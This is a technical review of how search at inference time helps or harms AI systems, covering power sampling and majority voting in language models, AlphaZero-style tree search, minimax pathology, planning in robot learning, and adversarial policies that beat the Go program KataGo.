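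Later work suggests that power sampling helps partly because it falls short of the sharpened distribution it is meant to sample from. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that several versions mostly keep the most probable candidates, and that simply selecting by probability reproduced most of the gains. They then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from 73% to 78% on the mathematics problems, but the base version collapsed into overly short answers. The weaker search methods had avoided this flaw because they never reached the sharpened distribution, much as narrow beams had avoided empty translations.

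Power sampling can also amplify flaws with little or no gain in accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy stayed at 10% on 90 problems and rose from about 10% to 14% on another 30, roughly matching greedy search. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

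### When confidence tracks correctness

Sharpening works when more probable answers are more often right. Zenn and Geiping tested this on six sets of questions. When they compared responses to different questions in the same set, the more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. This helps a developer decide which questions a model can handle, but a search has to choose among responses to the same question. Among those responses, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative about as often as it was positive, and it was positive on average only for the competition mathematics set. It also tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right, where search has the least to correct.

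Weighting each vote by the model's confidence adds little. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models on five test sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote.

How often a policy gives an answer can be a better guide. A policy is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives in 60% of samples are right 60% of the time. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly, but further training and step-by-step reasoning can undo this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%.

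Search can entrench errors even when the policy is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated policy gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40% on every question. A single sample is right 52% of the time on average, and a majority vote over many samples is right 60% of the time. But on the 40% of questions where the favored answer is wrong, voting reduces the chance of a correct output from 40% to almost zero.

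Training a policy on its own majority votes can make those votes less accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer or for being confident. Accuracy at first improved as much as it did with training on correct answers, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. In a similar experiment, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers became less accurate before the collapse. Removing the wrong majority answers from the training signal kept performance stable, but this required knowing which ones were wrong.

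## Tree search guided by a learned policy and value function

Unlike majority voting, tree search can use information that the policy lacks, because it examines the positions each move leads to. It can therefore improve on the policy's top-ranked move, but errors in the value function can also make its choice worse than the policy's.

### One round of the search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is the best-known example. One neural network supplies both the policy, which gives each legal move a probability P, and the value function, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) set out the algorithm in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. Each round of the search has four steps:

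1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, n is the move's number of visits, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c sets how much the program explores. It repeats this at each later position until it reaches one that is new to the tree.
2. It adds the new position to the tree, and the policy gives a probability to each move there.
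3. The value function evaluates the position. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. The program passes this value back along the path, updating the average and the visit count of every move on it.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c = 1. The favourite has P = 0.6, Q = 0.20 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.27. A second move has P = 0.3, Q = 0.15 and 20 visits, and scores about 0.29. The next visit goes to the second move, although its average value is lower, because the program has examined it less. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

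Tree search normally improves on the policy because the policy predicts good moves from the current position alone, while the search averages evaluations of many later positions. Some of those positions are easier to evaluate, and some are finished games.

AlphaZero then trains its policy to match the share of search visits that each move received, and its value function to predict who won the game. If the policy gave a move a 5% probability and the search gave it 60% of the visits, training raises that probability, so the next search starts from a better guess.

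### Moves that the policy neglects

The policy's probabilities also determine which moves the search examines, so a blind spot in the policy can persist. Suppose c = 1 and the search initially rates an unexplored move 0.5 below the favourite. The move's exploration bonus is P√N, and the search first tries the move when this bonus reaches 0.5, after about (0.5/P)² visits. The favourite's own small bonus delays this slightly. The last column includes this delay, assuming the favourite has all the remaining probability.

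| Policy's probability for the move | (0.5/P)² | Visits before the first try |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 41 |
| 1% | 2,500 | about 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | about 252,000 |

Search can therefore correct the policy's neglect of a move, but halving the probability the policy gives the move quadruples the number of visits needed before the search tries it. Random draws from the policy would produce the one-in-1,000 move about once in 1,000 draws. Tree search takes 250 times as long because it spends its visits on moves that look better. If the neglected move started with the same estimated value as the favourite, the search would try it after about 1,000 visits.

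One visit to the move isn't enough for the program to play it. Suppose the 1% move is much better than the favourite, and the value function immediately rates it that way. Nearly every further visit then goes to the new move, but it needs about 2,700 more to overtake the favourite. A program that stopped after 4,000 visits would still play the wrong move.

Replies the policy neglects are harder to find deeper in the tree, because each position there receives only some of the visits. If 1,000 of a search's 10,000 rounds pass through a position, the search will never examine a reply there that the policy gives a 1% probability and whose initial value is 0.5 below the favourite's.

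In the version that Grupen and colleagues describe, every unvisited move starts at Q = 0, the value of an even position. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that the favourite move has a value of 0.5, which is a 75% chance of winning in a game without draws. When the program is losing, the favourite's value is below 0, so unvisited moves start above it and the search tries them almost at once. Blind spots in the policy are therefore most likely to survive when the value function estimates that the program is ahead.

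Training can reinforce a blind spot as well as remove it. In a search of 50 visits, a move with a policy probability of 5% and a gap of 0.5 gets no visits, so training lowers its probability further. To counter this, developers usually add random noise to the policy's probabilities during training games.

### Errors in the value function

An error in the value function can persist however many positions the search visits, because the same function evaluates every unfinished position. Averaging over 1,000 positions would almost remove errors that were independent from one position to the next, but it does not remove an error that the positions share. For example, suppose the function overrates every position with a certain weak formation by 0.3. If the formation persists throughout a branch, the average for that branch is also 0.3 too high. The search can correct this error only by looking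 far enough ahead to reach the end of the game or positions that the function evaluates correctly.

Grupen and colleagues looked for such errors in games with known solutions. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. With search, the program soon played perfectly. Yet its value function was wrong about the winner with high confidence in roughly 4% of positions, mostly ones that rarely or never appeared in training. In some of these positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value function predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training rewards accuracy in the policy and the value function separately, so it doesn't require them to agree.

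The researchers then tested a 4×4 version of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, making AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest so that games reached unfamiliar positions. Across 100,000 games, they collected 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.6 and 2.4, where 4 means predicting a certain loss in a won position. Normal play with search had hidden these errors. Grupen and colleagues suggest that similar errors may explain why simple adversarial strategies can beat much stronger programs, such as KataGo in Go.

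They also changed the training so that AlphaZero sometimes chose its moves by looking one move ahead with the value function, which encouraged the policy and the value function to agree. AlphaZero also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, using the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In the positions collected from 4×4 tic-tac-toe, the average error fell by 55%, and disagreement between the policy and the value function fell by 76%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the researchers had chosen positions where AlphaZero made mistakes. But the average error on unfamiliar positions in ordinary tic-tac-toe also fell by more than half. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a later account of the work, reports that the new policy also played much better without search.

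### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl all found artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax made the choice of move less accurate. Minimax was the standard search method in chess programs at the time. It searches a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player chooses their best move.

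*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that in all but a few games of an infinite family, a program's accuracy approaches that of random choice as it searches deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. In these games, every position has the same number of moves, and every winning position offers the same mix of good and bad ones. The result holds for almost any evaluation function whose errors are independent of one another and equally common at every depth.

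The simplest of these games has two moves in every position. A winning player has one move that keeps the win and one that gives it away, while both of a losing player's moves lose. Suppose the evaluation outputs only "win" or "loss" and is wrong 10% of the time.

| Moves searched ahead | Correct choices in winning positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 53% |

Accuracy falls because minimax depends on the best-looking option at each step, so one wrong evaluation can change the result for a whole branch. As the search deepens, both moves are also more likely to receive the same score, which forces the program to choose between them at random.

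Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so chess must break at least one of these conditions. One condition is that neighbouring positions have unrelated errors and values, but a chess player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning a few moves later, whichever reasonable moves follow. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews later models in which such similarity between neighbouring positions was enough to remove the problem. Real games also have early endings, such as checkmates, which give the search some exact results. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that deeper search stops being harmful in a pathological game if enough positions become endings at random.

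However, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that looking ahead was sometimes counterproductive in two chess endgames, the 8-puzzle and a modified version of the board game kalah. *Thinking Too Much* describes this as a practical problem in pathfinding programs.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether the search used in Go programs can have the same problem. They ran a version without a learned policy on artificial games in which they could control how often a wrong move turned a win into a loss. When every wrong move did so, accuracy fell as the search grew from 10 rounds to 100,000, whatever the other settings. The problem almost disappeared when only half of the wrong moves did so.

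They also proved that this can happen with a perfect evaluation function, if the program explores so much that it examines all moves almost equally. The search then averages good and bad replies, so the moves it is choosing between get nearly the same value. The proof requires an exploration constant above 8,000 for a search of 1,000 rounds, whereas Grupen and colleagues used 2. The experiments showed the problem at much lower constants, but they drew each position's evaluation independently, which makes them closer to Nau's games than to chess.

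### Adding search to a trained agent

Value functions for video games and robots often make their largest errors on actions that the policy rarely takes, which are the actions that a search adds. Nau's model doesn't include this kind of failure.

In 2021, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues reported in *Improve Agents without Retraining* that adding tree search to trained Atari agents often lowered their scores. The agents were trained with a method called Rainbow and already played better than people. For each possible sequence of actions up to a certain length, the search used an exact simulator to find the rewards, then added the value function's estimate for the final state. It chose the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Scores fell in several of the five games tested, sometimes to the level of random play, and the loss was worst when the search looked only one step ahead.

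In one example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling, the ball was dropping to the left, and the agent's value function correctly rated moving left as the best action. But the agent was about to lose the ball, so the function gave the state after moving left a realistically low value. The agent had rarely visited the states that followed other actions, and the function overestimated their values, so the search moved the paddle right. Across whole games, the agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

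Taking the highest of several noisy estimates makes this worse. Suppose that all the alternatives to the policy's action are equally good, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. With three alternatives, as in Breakout, the highest estimate will be about 0.8 points too high on average. With 17, as in Frostbite, the game where search did the most harm, it will be 1.8 points too high.

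Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by penalizing every sequence that began with an action other than the policy's choice. The penalty was larger when the value function's estimates for such actions changed more between the current state and the next. With the penalty, search improved the original agents in all five games, and deeper search helped more. Scores often doubled, although the researchers had tuned the size of the penalty. The original problem did not appear in Asteroids, where plain search worked just as well.

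Agents that used search throughout their training didn't need the correction, because their value function was trained on the states that the search reached. After two days of training, agents that searched four steps ahead outscored Rainbow in four out of five games. AlphaZero has the same protection, since its value function is trained on games played with search.

#### Accurate models and inflated values

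In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in simulated robots. They showed that search can fail even when the program's model of the environment is accurate, although poor planning is commonly attributed to model errors that build up over a long simulation.

Their first example is a chain of states with a reward at the end. At each state, one of ten actions moves the agent forward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. The search draws 1,000 random sequences of n actions and simulates them perfectly. A random sequence contains only correct actions with probability 1/10^n, so the search finds at least one good sequence with probability

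1 − (1 − 1/10^n)^1000.

This probability is 0.63 when the search looks three steps ahead and about 10^−7 when it looks ten steps ahead. A perfect value function doesn't help, because every sequence the search is likely to draw ends in the dead end and has a true value of zero.

The example shows the weakness of random proposals more than of search in general. An agent that took the action with the highest value would succeed every time, and in practice so would a search guided by a good policy. If the policy chose the correct action 90% of the time, about 35% of its ten-step sequences would be entirely correct.

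The researchers then compared two learning methods with similar designs, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally plans its actions, while MR.Q learns a model of the environment but acts directly from its policy. The researchers removed the planner from TD-MPC2 and added it to MR.Q. The planner draws sequences of three actions, some from the policy and some at random, and scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state. After several rounds of drawing new sequences near the best ones, it carries out only the first action and then plans again.

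Planning lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. On a simulated humanoid standing task with a maximum score of 1,000, MR.Q lost 757 points, while TD-MPC2 gained 234. MR.Q had the more accurate model of the environment on 13 of the 17 tasks, so a worse model can't explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues instead blame overestimated values. Both methods train the value function using estimates of how good the next state would be if the policy acted there. But when the planner controls the robot, the data show the results of the planner's actions, which may be quite different from the policy's. The value function therefore has to extrapolate to the policy's actions, and if it overestimates their value, the data may never correct it. Training the value function on the planner's actions would remove the mismatch but require running the planner for every training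 example, which is 256 times per update with the usual settings.

The measurements fit this explanation. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused it to overestimate values on nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest on the one task where planning helped. For TD-MPC2, overestimation was high on the five tasks where planning hurt.

To remedy this, Chang and colleagues' method, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. An action therefore scores well only if all ten estimates are high. The estimates tend to be close for familiar actions and to vary for unfamiliar ones, so using the lowest tends to reduce the scores of unfamiliar actions. Other researchers have used similarly pessimistic estimates with language models. The table gives average scores on four sets of tasks, each with its own scale.

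| Tasks | MR.Q, no planning | MR.Q with planning | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q includes a few other changes, but its score depended heavily on the number of value functions. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Going from ten to twenty made little difference. Taking the lowest of ten estimates also slightly improved TD-MPC2's average on all four sets, though the gain on Gym was within the margin of error.

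The results are less favourable on DeepMind Control, where the remedy removed most of the harm from planning but MR.Q still did slightly better without planning. On the humanoid with hands, ordinary planning improved MR.Q's score even without the remedy. Overestimation therefore explains much of the harm, but it doesn't fully predict when planning will be worth using.

### Planning that repairs an imitation policy

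Planning can be especially useful for a policy that learned only by copying demonstrations, because it has only been trained on situations the expert encountered. If a robot arm misses a handle by a centimetre, it may be in a position that no demonstration contains, and its next action may increase the error.

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) address this with SAILOR, described in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. The imitation policy proposes the next eight actions, and a planner tries 256 small adjustments to them in a learned model of the environment. A reward model scores the predicted results by how closely they resemble the expert's, and a value function estimates the reward that would follow. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

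SAILOR outperformed the imitation policy on all 12 simulated tasks, which included opening a door and using a tool to push a cube. The imitation policy still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations. SAILOR also practised in the environment, which the imitation policy didn't, so planning may not explain all of its advantage. But practice alone doesn't explain it either, because a method that used the same kind of reward to update the policy directly did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much practice.

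The researchers also restarted failed attempts from a point where success was still possible and let SAILOR take over. SAILOR completed tasks that the policy alone had failed, so in these cases search corrected the policy's mistakes.

SAILOR's performance held up when its planner tried eight times as many adjustments as in training, so more search did not expose a new flaw in the score, at least over the range tested. Several features of SAILOR probably help. It keeps its plans near the policy's proposals, and it retrains the reward model and value function on what happens when the planner acts. It also trains five value functions and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. It periodically trains the policy to copy the planner's choices, so the policy learns to recover from some of its own mistakes. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* reports similar recoveries in simulated driving.

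### Search that stays close to human play

Designers sometimes want a program to keep some of the policy's habits. A chess program that predicts what a person will play, for example, should keep some human mistakes. Imitation alone doesn't achieve this well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that models that copy people's moves often play worse than those people.

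*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tests adding a small amount of search, 50 rounds per move, to policies trained on human games. It builds on a proof that AlphaZero-style search approximately maximizes the average value of its moves minus a penalty for departing from the policy, measured by a form of KL divergence. A larger exploration constant c strengthens the penalty, and more visits weaken it. The table shows how often each version predicted the move a person had played.

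| Players | Policy alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search predicted human moves slightly better than the policy alone, and with some settings it also won more than 90% of games against that policy. People look ahead too, so a policy without search misses some of the moves they find. With a weaker penalty for departing from the policy, the predictions became worse than the policy's own. The drop was largest for the weakest players, probably because search removed mistakes that these players make.

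Jacob and colleagues then studied Diplomacy without messages between players. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of alliances and conquest in which all players move at once, so the researchers used a different search with an explicit KL penalty. With a strong penalty, the search predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With a weak penalty, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better.

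In games against a mixed group of programs, search with the weak penalty averaged 32.9% of the points, search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, and the imitation policy averaged 7.9%. The small difference between the two searches could be chance, but there are still good reasons to expect staying near human play to help. Success in Diplomacy depends on predicting what other players will do, and the value function learned from human games, so it is likely to be more accurate in positions human players would reach.

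## How much search protects Go programs against adversarial opponents

In ordinary games, a Go program rarely reaches the positions that its value function misjudges most badly, but an opponent can learn to steer the game towards them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to do this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They then measured how well additional search protected it.

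KataGo searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. Without search, its policy plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move and is far stronger than any person at 4,096 visits.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

KataGo learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did, but the researchers trained a new program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

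The adversary also searches, usually with 600 visits per move. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, so it can plan to exploit mistakes KataGo is likely to make. It models KataGo as playing without search, because simulating a full search at every reply would be too slow.

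A new adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began by training it against early, weak versions. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's visits, eventually to 131,072 per move.

### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It exploited the way a game of Go ends. Players take turns placing a stone or passing, each trying to control more of the board, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

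This adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree that those stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The rules for computer Go have no such step, and KataGo gets no points for empty areas that still contain enemy stones, so it needs to capture those stones before passing. Instead it passes, the adversary passes too, and KataGo loses.

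KataGo had trained on these rules. Yet in each of 250 sampled games, its value function estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, and it won only three of those games.

A small amount of search protected KataGo from the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. A slower version of the adversary, which simulated KataGo's search, still won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Search works well here because the loss is only two moves away. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends and the search reaches the actual result.

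### The cyclic attack

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against this version. It found a different weakness. In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. The attack has four stages:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
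2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which can take more than 100 moves.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring of stones. They thought even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

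David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when that information is back where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says that this weakness was discovered around 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it. But rings are rare in normal play, and Wang and colleagues write that nobody knew an opponent could exploit the weakness consistently.

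The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a novice's rank in more than 2,300 public games online. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so playing strength is circular here. The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap. A person who sees that the ring is in danger can save it, which leaves the adversary too far behind to win.

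People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help. Both programs used 100,000 visits per move. The weakness is therefore broader than a few special sequences of moves.

### Giving KataGo more search

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary won as KataGo searched more. KataGo used the rule against early passing in the first row but not in the last two.

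| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% with the passing rule, 97.3% without | 1,052 and 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are uncertain because they come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but the overall decline from 4,096 visits is too large to be.

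This is a small improvement for such a large increase in search. Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier KataGo network would gain about 834 rating points from 50 times as much search, enough to win about 99% of games against the same network without the extra search. Against the adversary, about 2,400 times as much search raised KataGo's win rate from roughly 3% to 28%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

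The table may overstate the protection, because the adversary lost some games by modeling KataGo as playing without search. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those it had trapped the ring and was winning, but then let the ring escape. The researchers replayed these five positions with an adversary that simulated KataGo's search, and it found the winning move in all of them. In two of the positions, simulating 10 visits was enough. An attacker with a better model of KataGo would probably have won more than 82% of the games.

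### KataGo's last chance to win

More search might also help KataGo by leading it to form fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. To separate these effects, the researchers studied ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won. They gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

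| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings. But these positions came from an older, weaker adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. In 25 sampled games that the older adversary won, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

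The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits for each, about 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came from games KataGo had already lost, the results don't show how often a billion visits would fail across whole games, but they do show that some traps work even against far more search than is practical.

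### Why search finds the trap so late

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% most of the way through. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

This is probably because the value function overrates the ring in nearly every position where the ring is still on the board, so the search gets reliable evidence only from lines that reach or nearly reach the capture. Until the search explores those lines, almost every move appears to win, so little directs it toward the one that saves the ring.

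The number of visits a program needs to find a trap grows quickly with the trap's depth. Suppose that at each move, a fifth of the visits follow the line that leads to the capture. Out of a million visits, about 8,000 will reach a capture three moves away, but only two or three will reach one eight moves away.

The adversary's progress during training fits this explanation. Partway through, the adversary consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. The adversary's traps at that stage often closed within one or two moves. It started to beat KataGo with search after it learned to set traps that took longer to close.

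Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) show the same effect in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They built a position with a ring on an 11×11 board, in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, a Go program they had trained gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With the ring intact but 2,048 visits, the estimate was 6.5%, so a modest amount of extra search corrected most of the error on this small board.

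A commenter in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, calls this a horizon problem. The collapse is too many steps ahead for the network to detect, and the search may weight the moves leading to it so low that finding them takes an enormous number of visits.

KataGo's developers have since added a partial remedy for blind spots in general. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 for people who use the program to analyse games. If the user steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, its search from earlier positions becomes far more likely to find that move too. The feature was off by default at release, and it depends on someone looking in the right place, which can't be relied on during a game.

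### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games against the new network without search and none of 400 games with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

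Tseng and colleagues tested two more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued into 2024. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

The third was a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which could make a large ring hard to recognize as a whole. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the researchers trained a Go program with one from scratch. They estimate that it played slightly above the best human level at 65,536 visits.

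All three programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates at selected numbers of visits.

| Program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% |
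| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" version | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, "stalling" version | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly offers two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's apparently dead groups then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

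The first two defences worked well against attacks that the programs had already encountered. After Wu added examples of the gift attack and one of the cyclic attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But another adversary soon beat the new network with a larger ring. People see the different rings as the same trick and find them equally easy to defend against, but the networks didn't generalize well from one to the next.

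Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took about 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. Even so, the total computation used for the final adversary was only 26% of that used for the program it attacked. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this kind of adversarial training might work if varied attacks could be generated with less computation.

Convolution is unlikely to be the main cause of the vulnerability, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. As the transformer trained, it became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to this adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks, and the combination was more robust on a set of ring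 positions but still vulnerable. KataGo's May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, but these results give little reason to expect that a transformer alone would fix the problem.

### Which attacks more search stopped

The gift attack became much less successful when KataGo used more than about 1,024 visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but too little to find the loss that follows, which is always a small, fixed number of moves away. In a cyclic attack, the losing move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an adversary can counter deeper search by setting a trap that takes more moves to play out.

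Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand were consistent with this. The gift attack worked against KataGo without search but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The larger ring beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, and another cyclic attack beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits.

Some cyclic attacks also stopped working, however. The atari and stalling attacks, which both use rings, won only about one game in 20 at 4,096 visits. The final adversary from the nine rounds kept working at much higher visits. All three had trained against the same program with at most 512 visits, so the amount of search in training doesn't account for the difference. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the amount of training, the starting point or chance could explain it. They found progress hard to predict, as the original cyclic adversary improved little for a long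 time before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against much more search.

One adversary's failure at high visits is weak evidence that a program is safe. The atari attack almost never beat the KataGo from the nine rounds at 4,096 visits, but the final adversary from those rounds beat the same program in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The attacks that fade at high visits can succeed even when the adversary searches less than its victim. The gift, atari and stalling adversaries originally used 600 visits against their victims' 512, but when the researchers cut them to 64 visits, they still won between 55% and 91% of games. Without any search, they won 13–29%.

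### How much protection this is

There is a good case that search protects Go programs. In these tests, programs generally lost fewer games to a given adversary as they searched more. Search almost eliminated the passing trick, the gift attack and two of the cyclic attacks. Wang and colleagues also describe an independent study by Timbers and colleagues (2022), whose attack on a copy of AlphaZero won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Lan and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of attack, in which adding two moves could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. At 800 visits, the added moves hardly changed its estimate of who was winning.

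Finding an attack also takes more compute when the Go program uses search, because the attacker has to play many games against a slower opponent. The cyclic adversary first beat KataGo playing without search after the equivalent of 164 days of training on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Winning 65% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits took about 750 days.

But no practical amount of search protected any of these programs from the best attack against it. Tseng and colleagues compared how much search a program needed to beat each adversary with how much it needed to beat a copy of itself that used a fixed number of visits. The strongest adversaries took more search to beat, even though these adversaries play Go badly. Search therefore helps against a fixed opponent but is much less reliable against one that can keep training until it finds a deeper trap.

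These win rates describe the worst case the researchers could find, not how often KataGo makes such mistakes in normal games, where rings rarely form. The mistakes come from KataGo's value function, which misjudges certain positions, rather than from its objective, which is to win as the rules exactly define it. A search that reached the end of the game would correct these misjudgments. A chatbot that chooses among its drafts using a reward model that overrates flattery has no equivalent final result to correct the error.

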